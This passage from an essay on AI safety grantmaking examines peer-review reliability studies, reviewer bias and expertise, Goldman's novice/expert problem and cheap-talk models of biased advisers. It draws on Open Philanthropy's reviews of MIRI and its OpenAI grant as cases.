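The bleakest result comes from *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018), which recreated the NIH process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications and found no agreement in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research. Reviewers also disagreed on how to turn a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. The estimated reliability was zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.14.

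But NIH had funded all 25 of those applications, some of them after revision. Judges who can easily tell a concert pianist from a beginner may still disagree about 25 finalists. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, made this objection and tested it on data that included the weak applications. In one set of 72 biomedical proposals, Erosheva and colleagues put the reliability of a single review at 0.37 or 0.43, depending on the statistical method. When they looked only at the best of the same proposals, the estimates fell, in several cases to zero. *Ranking versus rating in peer review of research grant applications* describes a similar fall in a two-stage competition, from 0.54 in the first stage to 0.25 among the third of applicants invited to the second. (The second stage also used different criteria, which may explain part of the drop.)

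Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had far more reviews of each proposal. They used data from an experiment in which 412 scientists each reviewed three of 48 NIH proposals. NIH had funded half of the proposals at the first attempt and half only after revision, and the scientists saw the original versions. The average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would have taken twelve reviews.

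A much larger study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, September 2026), covers 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders, including two foundations and a cancer charity.

| Study | Proposals | Reliability of one review | Reliability of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pier and colleagues | 25, all funded | 0 | 0 |
| Forscher and colleagues | 48, all funded eventually | about 0.08 | 0.2 with three reviews |
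| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 after exclusions | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.50 to 0.65 with three to five reviews |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 72, weak and strong | 0.37 to 0.43 | above 0.6 with three reviews |

An AI safety funder probably belongs near the bottom of the table when sorting applications to an open call, and nearer the top when choosing from a shortlist. Suppose that true merit and average scores both follow bell curves, and that a funder backs the fifth of proposals with the best scores. With a reliability of 0.2, about 41% of its choices would be in the best fifth by merit, compared with about 57% at a reliability of 0.5 and 20% in a lottery.

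Forscher and colleagues found that reviewers agreed most about the investigator, perhaps because they can count papers and past grants. They agreed least about significance, where it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach a reliability of 0.5. This is a problem for the paired model, because the generalist can also count papers, and the funder hoped the reviewers would provide the rest of the judgement.

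Correcting for harsh or lenient reviewers would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues found that stable differences between reviewers accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and that removing all harshness and leniency would reduce disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular combination of reviewer and proposal. Reviewers who had to do an in-depth review disagreed about 6% less, so paying advisers for more time may help a little.

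Adding reviewers would help more, but the four Norwegian funders would have needed between 8 and 14 per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. Coefficient Giving's technical team made more than 200 grants in 2024 and 2025. Eight reviews per grant would have meant more than 1,600 reviews, not counting those of rejected proposals.

Reviewers agree more after discussing proposals together, but perhaps not because they judge them better. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 before discussion. Afterward, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels reviewing the same applications was −0.05, about the level of chance. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* (Pina, Hren and Marušić, 2015) examined 24,897 proposals to a European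 fellowship scheme. Three reviewers scored each proposal separately, then met to agree on a score, which very closely tracked the average of their separate scores. A small funder can therefore probably skip the meeting, but if it holds one, it should collect every reviewer's score beforehand.

Competent reviewers can still disagree often. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes low agreement mainly to the number of different qualities that reviewers have to weigh, and points out that it limits how closely any other judge can match them. If one review has a reliability of 0.25, even a perfect judge of merit would have a correlation of only 0.5 with that reviewer's marks. So a funder that finds that a new adviser or a language model often contradicts a trusted reviewer has learned very little about which is better.

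Reviewers may be more dependable when they reject proposals than when they approve them. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was fundable for 81% to 82% of the poorer applications and only 33% to 35% of the best. Some of this difference is due to chance, because if most scores fall below the fundable line, two reviewers will often both score a proposal below it. Still, the pattern fits the lie-detector case, where two competent advisers would probably both object to an experiment that can't tell lying from following an instruction, even if they would rank five sound experiments differently.

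### Reviewers who are close to the work

A funder can choose advisers who do almost exactly what the applicant does, or good researchers whose work is less closely related. Advisers who do similar work know more about it, but their friendships and favourite theories may bias them.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, separated the two effects at NIH. She treated a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work. Better applicants attract more citations, so a link between citations and grants would not by itself show that closeness helps. Li therefore compared applicants who had been cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members, who have more influence on a panel. An applicant cited by two permanent members should be no better a scientist, on average, than one cited by two temporary members, and the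 paper's online appendix supports this with data on applicants' quality. If the first applicant still does better, the likely reason is that the reviewers close to that applicant have more influence.

Li found that reviewers were more biased about projects in their own area but also better informed about them. A chart in the American Economic Association's *Do experts really know better?* shows that funding decisions matched a project's eventual quality, measured by later citations, more closely when reviewers had worked in related fields. Li concluded that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harm from bias, so a funder that insisted on impartial reviewers might make worse decisions. But the harm affects some people more than others. Li told the American Economic Association that a student from a minority or a rural institution might see a clubby field and decide not to enter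 it.

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) reports an experiment that seems to contradict this. A US medical school invited short proposals for research on endocrine disease and received 150. The researchers recruited 142 of the school's scientists, some from the field and some from well outside it, and randomly assigned each of them 15 proposals to score from 1 to 10. Reviewers and applicants were anonymous to each other. Reviewers from outside the field gave scores 0.37 points higher on average. The researchers also measured closeness more finely, using the keywords of each reviewer's publications, and found that the closest reviewers scored proposals about one point lower than the most distant. This is a large difference, since the scores had a standard deviation of 1.7 after accounting for the proposal and the reviewer. Using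 only the closest experts would have moved the average proposal more than 30 places in the ranking.

NIH reviewers favoured work close to their own, while Boudreau's reviewers were harder on it. The most likely explanation for the difference is that NIH reviewers knew whose proposal they were reading. Boudreau and colleagues think their reviewers were harsher because experts notice more flaws. If both explanations are right, knowing the subject makes reviewers stricter and knowing the applicant makes them more lenient. In AI safety, an adviser will often know both, even if names are hidden, because an applicant is easy to identify when only three people are known to be working on a particular kind of detector.

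The experiment can't show whether the insiders were too harsh or the outsiders too generous, since nobody observed the proposals' true quality. Either way, a generalist shouldn't assume that a proposal given a 7 by a distant expert is better than one given a 6 by a close expert. Having the same people score every proposal in a batch avoids some of this problem. Closer expertise doesn't bring agreement either. Hesselberg and colleagues expected hand-picked specialists to disagree less than general panel members, but found that they disagreed about 15% more. Funders may, however, have sent the specialists the hardest cases.

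Reviewers also gave lower marks to highly novel proposals. Boudreau and colleagues measured novelty by counting how many of a proposal's keyword pairs had never appeared together in the medical literature. They estimated that the most novel proposals scored 2.7 points lower than the least novel. Only the most novel fifth or so were penalized, and among conventional proposals a little more novelty raised the mark. The researchers couldn't assign novelty at random, so the most novel ideas may have been worse. But in another study, *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, a majority of reviewers also gave worse scores to riskier versions of a proposal. A funder that expects most of its value to come from a few unusual projects has reason to give less weight to a lukewarm review of an unusual project.

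### When staff depart from the ranking

Someone at the funder must then decide whether to follow the reviewers. Federal regulations make NIH reviewers' recommendations advisory, as the Good Science Project notes, so staff may fund a lower-ranked application over a higher-ranked one.

Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative Discretion in Scientific Funding*, compared the judgement of reviewers and staff in a prestigious NIH programme that pays for postdoctoral training. A panel scores the applicants, and administrators then choose whom to fund, sometimes departing from the order of the scores. The panel's scores were better than the administrators' choices at predicting who would go on to an independent research career, and also at predicting high-quality science.

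Economists often estimate the effect of a grant by comparing applicants just above a cut-off score with those just below it, assuming they are otherwise alike. Ginther and Heggeness warn that this comparison isn't valid when staff use their own discretion to choose among applicants near the cut-off. That discretion also makes it hard to judge how well staff choose, because an administrator who passes over an applicant with a strong score may know something that isn't in the data.

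Li and Agha found contrary evidence. About 1% of the grants in their sample had percentiles worse than 50, so staff must have made an exception for them. These grants earned more citations than expected from their scores. Staff may choose better when exceptions are rare and they have to defend each one than when they use their discretion routinely. The two programmes also differ, since one involved judging a young scientist's career and the other a project.

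Neither result tells us how a generalist would do. NIH program staff are mostly trained scientists, as are the program directors of ARPA-E, the US energy research agency, who have much more freedom to choose. If people with scientific training tend to lose accuracy when they overrule a panel, someone without it would probably do no better on the science. The generalist may still have good grounds to overrule an adviser about the team. (NIH itself has since moved further from its panels. Ginexi, in *The Executive Orders Blocking Your NIH Grant*, quotes a presidential order of August 2025 telling senior political appointees to use "their independent judgment" on awards, and NOTUS's *‘Graveyard for Grants’* reports that political reviews have left hundreds of grants in limbo.)

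### What a favourable review is worth

Suppose a funder receives 100 proposals, of which 20 deserve money, and sends each to a reviewer who is right 70% of the time. The reviewer approves 14 of the 20 good proposals and 24 (30%) of the 80 bad ones. Of the 38 approved proposals, 14 are good, so one favourable review raises the chance that a proposal is good from 20% to about 37%, which is still less than half.

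If a second reviewer is equally accurate and makes independent mistakes, both reviewers approve 9.8 good proposals and 7.2 bad ones on average, and the chance that a proposal approved by both is good rises to 9.8/17, or about 58%. Each independent approval multiplies the odds by 0.7/0.3, so a third would bring the chance to 76%. But requiring two approvals turns away more than half of the 20 good proposals, and requiring three would turn away about two thirds.

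The 70% figure is an assumption, but it isn't unfair to reviewers. It gives a success rate of 37% after one approval, which is close to the figure of about 41% calculated earlier for three NIH reviewers whose average score had a reliability of 0.2.

A second opinion helps much less if the two reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. If their mistakes are identical, the second reviewer approves whatever the first approved. The funder is left with the same 14 good and 24 bad proposals, so the chance that an approved proposal is good stays at 37%, and the funder has paid for two reviews. If the second reviewer instead repeats the first one's verdict half of the time and judges independently otherwise, two approvals raise the chance to only 43%. More than two thirds of the benefit of a fully independent second opinion is lost.

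The reliability figures would not reveal blind spots that reviewers share. Two reviewers who miss the same flaws can agree perfectly, and a funder that judged them by their agreement would rate them highly.

AI safety is a small field, and its researchers are likely to share errors, even leaving aside conflicts of interest. Many trained on the same few programmes, read the same papers and have discussed each other's ideas before any proposal arrives. If the usual way to test a lie detector is to instruct a model to lie, two advisers who have done it that way may both approve a proposal to do the same. Their judgments wouldn't be independent, even if they had never discussed the proposal.

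When the pool of reviewers is small, each person's habits have a lot of influence. The Kavli Trust, one of the Norwegian foundations, used twelve reviewers for 297 applications over eight years. They averaged about 110 reviews each, which is manageable for part-timers. Kavli's reviewers also disagreed, on average, nearly twice as much as those at the other three funders, which Hesselberg and colleagues attribute to the small pool.

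Funders can learn more by asking at least one person from outside the circle, such as a statistician or a machine-learning researcher with no ties to AI safety. Suppose this outsider is right only 60% of the time, because they don't know the literature, but their mistakes are unrelated to the first adviser's. If both approve a proposal, the chance that it is good rises to 47%, compared with 43% if the second approval comes from a more accurate insider who half echoes the first adviser. If the outsider is right only 55% of the time, however, the chance drops to about 42%, and the insider is the better choice.

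If the two reviewers are equally accurate and their errors are independent, an approval from one and a rejection from the other cancel out, and the chance that the proposal is good returns to 20%, its value before either review.

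## How a non-specialist weighs experts who disagree

When two equally reliable advisers disagree, a generalist has to work out which one to believe or find a decision that makes sense whichever is right. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) faced this problem in 2016 and published an unusually full account of what it did.

The applicant was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that used mathematics to study how a very capable AI system ought to reason. Much of its research agenda, called Agent Foundations, concerned logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to statements that would take too much computing to check, such as whether the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi is a 7. The work didn't always fit into an academic subfield, so few people were clearly qualified to judge it.

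### The MIRI review

MIRI sent Open Philanthropy five results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. The funder had asked for work by newer staff, because it wanted to know what another hire would add. The review then had five parts:

1. Technical advisers. Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, all AI researchers with other jobs, advised the funder part time. Two of them reviewed each of the four papers that MIRI had written up.
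2. Outside reviewers. Seven computer science professors and one graduate student also reviewed the papers. One paper got only a single outside review, because suitable readers were so hard to find.
3. The research agenda. Daniel Dewey, the program officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda and how it might make AI safer. He had many conversations with MIRI's staff.
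4. The organisation. Nick Beckstead, the lead investigator, asked MIRI about its management, staffing and budget.
5. The meeting. Beckstead, Dewey, the executive director Holden Karnofsky and the advisers spent a day comparing their impressions.

MIRI hadn't yet written up the fifth result, a new approach to logical uncertainty called logical induction, so it presented the result in person to Dewey and Christiano.

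Most reviewers found the papers technically non-trivial but unimpressive. One paper did impress its outside reviewer, and another got very mixed reviews. After talking to its advisers, Open Philanthropy compared the combined output to one to three years' work by "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student". The advisers strongly agreed that the agenda was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to world-changing AI within 20 years. They agreed less about its value if it didn't, and some thought versions of the agenda could be quite valuable.

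MIRI had predicted much of this. Before the reviews came in, it told Open Philanthropy that even if MIRI had made real progress, reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more discussion than they had time for. Open Philanthropy couldn't see a better way to assess MIRI's progress.

The funder gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. To help MIRI grow as fast as possible, it would have given $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more full-time researchers.

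MIRI (2016) called the reviews "generally negative" but thought that most of the criticisms were reasonable, or at least would take a longer conversation to resolve. Its main objection was that two of the papers reviewers had considered unimportant had led directly to logical induction, which MIRI regarded as a more significant result. So either the work was badly explained in the papers, or anyone would have struggled to see its importance from the papers alone.

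In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The yearly amount, $1.25 million, was not far below what it had refused the year before. The main reason for the grant was a single very positive review of logical induction. The reviewer was interested in AI safety and was considered outstanding by at least one close adviser and by the machine-learning field. Staff had never found anyone so well qualified who was comparably excited about MIRI's research. The balance of the advisers' opinions still left the funder sceptical, but it now had a much stronger case that the research had a nontrivial chance of proving extremely valuable. Research can have such a chance even if most experts don't like it. The funder had also made more AI grants by then, so a large one would look less like a special endorsement.

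One enthusiastic review is weaker evidence if the funder has asked many people. Suppose mediocre research has a 5% chance of delighting any one reviewer. With thirteen independent reviewers, the chance that it delights at least one is 1 − 0.95¹³, or about 49%. Most of the people Open Philanthropy consulted hadn't reviewed logical induction, so this calculation exaggerates the problem in MIRI's case. Still, a generalist who commissions reviews should count all of them.

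MIRI's prediction is a reason to take the enthusiastic review more seriously. Suppose the funder starts at 50% that the work is valuable, and that reviewers would be unimpressed by 95% of worthless work and 90% of valuable work. One unimpressed reviewer lowers the chance only to 49%, while one impressed reviewer raises it to 67%. If MIRI predicted the reviewers' behavior correctly, Open Philanthropy was right to react more strongly to one good review than to one bad one. But a group doing poor work could make the same prediction, so the funder would need an independent reason to believe it.

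### What the advisers left undecided

The advisers gave fairly clear answers about how much progress the papers represented and how valuable the agenda would be if deep learning succeeded quickly. But even with all the reviews, staff thought that someone could make a case for any grant from zero to $1.5 million a year.

It was still unclear how much weight to give Christiano, who had thought about the relevant problems the longest and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI. Staff thought he might be more optimistic because he understood the problem better. But people who spend years on a problem may also come to overrate work on it. The other advisers couldn't settle this by voting, because they were the people he disagreed with.

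Staff also had to judge the value of having some researchers who were unusually pessimistic about standard approaches to AI, and how much credit MIRI deserved for describing the problem of aligning AI with human values as early as 2001. They considered what the size of the grant would signal to others, and they counted the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review as a reason to pay something.

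A good generalist could have handled several of these questions. They could also have seen that MIRI had at least $2.4 million in reserve, more than a year's spending, so a smaller grant wouldn't force it to close. But judging whether MIRI's approach was different in a useful way required knowing what everyone else in the field was doing. Dewey also spent his 100 hours trying to understand the research himself, and the paired model doesn't assign that job to anyone. An adviser could do it, but would need ten weeks at ten hours a week.

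Few grants can justify this much work. Coefficient Giving's technical team made a little over 200 grants in 2024 and 2025. Spending 100 hours on each would have taken about 20,000 hours, the equivalent of five people working full-time for both years.

### Five kinds of evidence

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good reason to trust one of two rival experts while remaining a novice. He called a statement esoteric if the novice can't check it and exoteric if they can. He also listed five kinds of evidence that might help the novice choose.

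A recent case is a harder test than MIRI. *More on Deferral*, a May 2026 post by Alex Lawsen, describes decisions with tens of millions of dollars at stake. Lawsen, who makes grants on Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, had asked two of the world's top five or so experts the same question and received contradictory answers. These were governance grants, but the problem would be the same for technical research.

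| Goldman's evidence | MIRI, 2016 and 2017 | Lawsen's two experts |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | Written reviews, MIRI's replies and a day of discussion | Lawsen relied on these |
| Agreement from other experts | Most reviewers unimpressed | One against one, with about three equally good people left to ask |
| Ratings and credentials | A highly rated reviewer tipped the 2017 decision | Both near the top of the field |
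| Interests and biases | Staff avoided papers that Christiano might have worked on | Not stated |
| Track records | MIRI had described the alignment problem early | Not stated |

Credentials and numbers are the easiest kinds of evidence for a generalist to use, and they were no help to Lawsen. Numbers can mislead even when they aren't tied, because advisers may share their mistakes. Suppose expert X believes that an experiment is sound, and expert Y agrees. Goldman showed that Y's agreement adds to the evidence only if

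P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is sound) > P(Y agrees | X believes it, and it is unsound).

A disciple who repeats whatever X says will agree whether X is right or wrong, so the disciple's opinion adds no evidence. Goldman thought such dependence was widespread. A generalist with two advisers could ask each how they reached their view, including whether they had already talked to the other.

Goldman thought track records might be the novice's best evidence, because a prediction that only experts can make today may be one that anybody can check later. In 2000, for example, only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would see a solar eclipse on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right must know something, and can then help the novice find other experts. A generalist could therefore ask advisers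 for forecasts, such as whether a lie detector that works on one language model will work on a second, and record the answers. This would take little effort, but a useful record would take a year or two to build, and the advisers who best predict experimental results may not be the best judges of which experiments matter.

The remaining evidence is the experts' arguments, which Goldman said a novice can use in two ways. A novice who can see that an argument's premises are true and support its conclusion has direct grounds for believing the conclusion. A novice who can't see this can still watch the experts debate. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, the first probably knows more. Goldman warned that this second method is delicate, because a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can seem better informed than they are.

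Goldman reached a mixed verdict, which not everyone accepts. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* agrees that novices shouldn't settle the question themselves, since experts have a large advantage from their training, but argues for giving up on the problem altogether. A foundation can't quite do this because it has to answer the applicant, but it can sometimes make a good decision without knowing which expert is right.

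Suppose the $600,000 lie detector would be worth $3 million to the funder if it worked and nothing if it didn't. The grant is then worthwhile if the chance of success is above 20%. One adviser puts the chance at 60% and the other at 5%. If the funder gives the optimist a weight of w and the pessimist the rest, the grant is worth making when

0.6w + 0.05(1 − w) > 0.2,

which means when w is more than about 27%. The generalist doesn't have to decide which adviser is right, only whether the optimist deserves a little over a quarter of their trust. Open Philanthropy reasoned in a similar way when it supported MIRI partly because its own assessment might be wrong. General skill helps a lot with this sort of calculation, although somebody still has to say what a working lie detector would be worth.

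### Learning to talk like a specialist

Lawsen thought a grantmaker has to develop their own view rather than simply pick the expert they like most. They do this by asking each expert how they think things work, checking whether the explanation holds up, objecting where it doesn't, and judging the reply. Lawsen found this far easier in a subject where the grantmaker is fluent.

Suppose one adviser objects that the lie detector may have learned only to recognise the instruction to lie, and another replies that the team will test it on a second set of prompts. A generalist who tracks which objections have been answered would count this one as answered. Someone with technical knowledge would ask whether the second set of prompts also contains an instruction to lie, because if it does, the test doesn't address the objection.

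Fluency also helps a grantmaker notice when an expert has answered a related question instead of the one that matters. An adviser might say, correctly, that the team's method is standard, and a generalist might conclude that it will work here. According to Lawsen, asking the right question doesn't always prevent this. Sometimes there is no obvious question or person to ask.

Lawsen had an incentive to stress technical knowledge, because the post advertised jobs for people with technical backgrounds. But Lawsen's colleagues also try to consult one of the best-placed experts in the world on every big decision, and Lawsen says they often manage it. If a funder with that access still wants more technical knowledge on its staff, better advisers probably won't remove the need for it.

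A grantmaker may be able to become fluent in a technical field without ever doing research. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans call this interactional expertise. *Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) argues that a person can come to understand a field by talking with its members for long enough, without taking part in the work. Collins and Evans tested this understanding through conversation, not practical skill, and thought that it could be as good as a practitioner's for making technical judgements. The boldest version of the idea, the strong interactional hypothesis, is that such a person could in principle pass as a practitioner in any test that uses only language.

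Collins was the original example. In the mid-1990s he began immersing himself in the community of physicists looking for gravitational waves, and by the end of the decade he was joining in their technical discussions. According to American Scientist, he could pass for an expert although he couldn't do the experiments or work through the mathematics. In 2000 he had a heated argument with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to build detectors four kilometres long. Collins said a 40-metre prototype hadn't taught the team enough about noise to build the big machines with confidence. Barish replied that the prototype was already about sensitive enough to small movements, and that matching that performance over a longer distance was just engineering.

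Collins based his side of the argument on the views of Bob Spero, a disaffected LIGO scientist. A grantmaker has to do something similar when two experts disagree, taking the best objection from one, putting it to the other and understanding the reply. Collins could do this without being a physicist, but he had spent several years among physicists.

Some experiments support the idea. In an imitation game, a judge questions a practitioner and someone pretending to be one, and tries to tell them apart by their answers. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that judges could not distinguish people who had spent enough time in a group's conversation from its full members, while people who hadn't were easier to spot. Collins and Evans also ran games with blind people to find out where the idea would fail, and were surprised that it didn't. They admit that the idea is hard to test,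 since researchers have to show that a successful pretender learned only from talk.

Passing such a test doesn't show that someone can make good grants or tell which experiments will work. Somebody who has learned to talk like a safety researcher may also have learned the field's mistakes. Collins and Evans also suggest that fluency fades or becomes distorted without regular contact with people who do the work, though they think this needs testing. If so, a grantmaker who talks to researchers all week would be more likely to stay fluent than a generalist who emails an adviser once a month.

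The paired model has no obvious place for this kind of person. A generalist who spent three or four years in constant conversation with safety researchers would no longer be a generalist in Green-Lowe's sense, but wouldn't be a working researcher either. A funder could hire experienced foundation staff and expect them to become fluent, but it would need another way to judge experiments in the meantime.

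### Advisers with something to gain

The advisers so far have disagreed honestly, but an adviser may also want a particular applicant to get the money. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much useful information such an adviser can pass on when there is no penalty for misleading the listener.

In the simplest version, θ is the grant the funder would choose if it knew everything the adviser knows. θ lies between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The adviser would prefer a grant of θ + b, where b is their bias, and the funder knows b. Each side's loss is proportional to the square of the difference between the actual grant and the one it prefers. If 1 stands for $1 million, a bias of 0.1 means the adviser always wants the applicant to get $100,000 more than the funder would choose to give.

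The funder can't just ask for an exact figure. If it believed what it heard, an adviser who thought that the right grant was $400,000 would say $500,000. If the funder then learned to subtract $100,000, the adviser would say $600,000, and so on. But the adviser can be believed if they only say "low" or "high". Suppose "low" means a value of θ between 0 and t, and "high" means a value between t and 1. The funder's best replies are the midpoints, t/2 and (1 + t)/2. An adviser who sees exactly t has to be indifferent between the two replies, so their preferred grant, t + b, must be halfway between them:

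t + b = ½[t/2 + (1 + t)/2], which gives t = ½ − 2b.

If b = 0.1, then t = 0.3. The funder gives $150,000 when the adviser says "low", meaning less than $300,000, and $650,000 when the adviser says "high", meaning more than $300,000. An adviser who knows the right grant is $320,000 would like the funder to give $420,000. That is closer to $650,000 than to $150,000, so the adviser says "high" and the funder pays about twice what it should.

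*Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) gives the general rule. With N messages, each interval has to be 4b longer than the one before, and the intervals have to add up to 1. The shortest then has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1). This is positive only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

An adviser can send two credible messages if the adviser's bias, b, is below 1/4, three if it is below 1/12 and four if it is below 1/24. With b = 0.1, for example, the limit is two. When b is 1/4 or more, nothing the adviser says is informative. The choice of words doesn't matter, and Dean (2017) notes in *Cheap Talk* that the adviser might as well use the names of football teams.

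Without advice, the funder's best choice is $500,000, and its typical error (the root mean square) is about $289,000. An adviser with a bias of 0.1 reduces the error to about $176,000, so even quite biased advice is worth having. But more than half of the error remains, even though the adviser knows the right answer exactly. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that both sides do better on average when advice is more detailed, so the adviser also loses from the lack of detail.

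Real advisers should usually do better than this, because many of them dislike misleading people and want funders to keep trusting them. The model is also about deliberate exaggeration. An adviser who sincerely overrates their friends by the same amount each time does less harm, because a funder that knows the amount can subtract it.

### The OpenAI grant

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, then a non-profit AI lab. This was 60 times its first grant to MIRI. In its published account, Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, lived in the same house as its executive director, Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Amodei and Christiano were also two of the four advisers who had reviewed MIRI.

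Open Philanthropy wanted to work closely with an organisation that was advancing AI, employed top researchers and aimed to build world-changing systems. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors". Staff also visited OpenAI and consulted other labs and safety organisations. They expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, under which Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, so the case for the grant didn't depend on a technical judgement of particular experiments.

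A reader of the disclosure can't tell how much Amodei's and Christiano's jobs affected their advice, and it would have been hard for the funder to tell too. But the disclosure doesn't show that their advice was bad. They may have known more about OpenAI than anyone else the funder could have asked, and people often join an organisation because they already think well of it.

Drug studies show how large such effects might be. Goldman cites research finding that 38% of studies of new cancer drugs with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias may not explain the whole gap, because companies may have sponsored studies mainly of their more promising drugs. Either way, a favourable conclusion from a company's study is weak evidence, because nearly all of them are favourable, while an unfavourable one deserves close attention.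 A generalist can treat advisers the same way, and should probably listen if someone who works for the applicant advises against the grant.

### Remedies and what they cost

A funder can exclude advisers who have ties to the applicant. For the OpenAI grant, this would have removed two of the four people who had reviewed MIRI. Excluding them also loses knowledge, because people close to a project tend to understand it better, as Li found at the NIH. In the MIRI review, the eight outside reviewers probably had the least at stake, but Open Philanthropy used them only to help judge MIRI's progress. It relied on its advisers and staff to judge whether the research would make AI safer, which mattered at least as much.

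Disclosure is easier, and it lets the funder estimate the adviser's bias, b, and interpret the advice accordingly. This protects the funder from being fooled, but it doesn't supply the detail that the adviser leaves out. In Crawford and Sobel's model, an adviser with a bias of 0.1 can send only two messages, even though the funder already knows the bias exactly.

Asking several advisers helps more if they lean in different directions. Lu (2017) extended the model to more than one adviser and found that someone in a funder's position should prefer advisers with small and opposite biases, but still won't learn the whole truth. For the lie detector, a funder might ask one researcher who builds such detectors and another who thinks the money should go to tests for dangerous abilities. The funder then has to pay two advisers and weigh their conflicting advice.

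The funder can also ask for claims that somebody else can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a separate line of theory, begun by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in which advisers can hide information but can't lie about it. An adviser is free to exaggerate a rating such as "7 out of 10", but if the adviser writes that every test prompt contains an instruction to lie, a generalist can read the prompts and check. Many technical claims are harder to check, and the generalist may not notice what a friendly adviser has left out.

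The funder could also discourage advisers from misleading it. It could tell them that a second reader will check one review in ten, keep a record of their forecasts, and stop using anyone whose advice turns out to be slanted. This depends on finding out that the advice was slanted, which can take years for research. It may also put off good advisers, who have other things to do and don't much need the fee.

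A funder that employs its own specialist depends less on what advisers choose to tell it. But the benefit may be smaller than it looks, because a biased adviser may reveal less to a decision maker who has some information of their own, as Moreno de Barreda (2010) showed in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*. Specialists also tend to come from the field they fund, so they may have friends among the applicants.

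Here the paired model has an advantage. The 2017 disclosure concerned the funder's executive director as well as its advisers. The director lived with two of the applicant's researchers, and a generalist from a conventional foundation probably wouldn't have had such close ties. A funder could give the final decision to such a generalist and let people with ties to the applicant only advise. But the generalist would still have needed AI researchers to judge whether OpenAI was one of the leading labs, and some of the best-informed researchers would have worked there.

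## Choosing research directions and creating new projects

An adviser can answer a question about research only after someone asks it. When three researchers apply for $600,000 to build a lie detector, their proposal suggests most of the questions, and a generalist can forward it to an adviser and ask whether the experiment would work. In active grantmaking, there is no proposal yet, so someone at the foundation has to come up with the idea for the lie detector first.

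A generalist could ask researchers what the field most needs, as specialists also do. But researchers will often suggest something close to their own work, since that is what they know and believe in. Somebody still has to compare, for example, lie detectors with tests for dangerous abilities, and a part-time adviser may have thought hard about only one of them.

A good adviser can partly make up for weak ideas by picking the best, but needs many to choose from. Suppose an adviser can always identify the best idea on a list, that the value of ideas follows a bell curve, and that a specialist's average idea is one standard deviation better than a generalist's. The best of ten ideas from the generalist would be about as good as the best of two from the specialist. To match ten ideas from the specialist, the generalist would need about a hundred, and the adviser would have to read them all.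 If the gap were only a quarter of a standard deviation, the generalist would need about 17. Nobody has measured the gap, and it is probably much wider for some kinds of project than for others.

### From a gap to a new organisation

Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Coefficient Giving's AI governance and policy team, described the process in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* (2025). Staff outline a project that would fill a critical gap, headhunt a founder, and persuade them to take the money and build it, changing the plan to suit the founder's strengths. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser added that staff also help the new project start quickly. The team turned to this approach because it wasn't getting good applications for much of the work it wanted done.

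Finding gaps in the field is the hardest part of this work to hand to an adviser. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026), Julian Hazell, who spent two and a half years on Muehlhauser's team, writes that a grantmaker has to form views on questions such as which dangers matter most, who is already working on them, what is holding those people back and what nobody is doing. Grantmakers form these views by reading and by talking to many researchers, founders and policy experts.

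Some gaps are more technical than others. Muehlhauser's list included policy work in neglected countries, which somebody with good political contacts might notice. It also included software to stop thieves copying a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make the model work. To notice that gap, a grantmaker would need some idea of how AI companies move data and what their existing defences miss. Other gaps are easier to find. Hazell says even a week's shallow look at an area the team had never properly investigated could turn up exciting opportunities.

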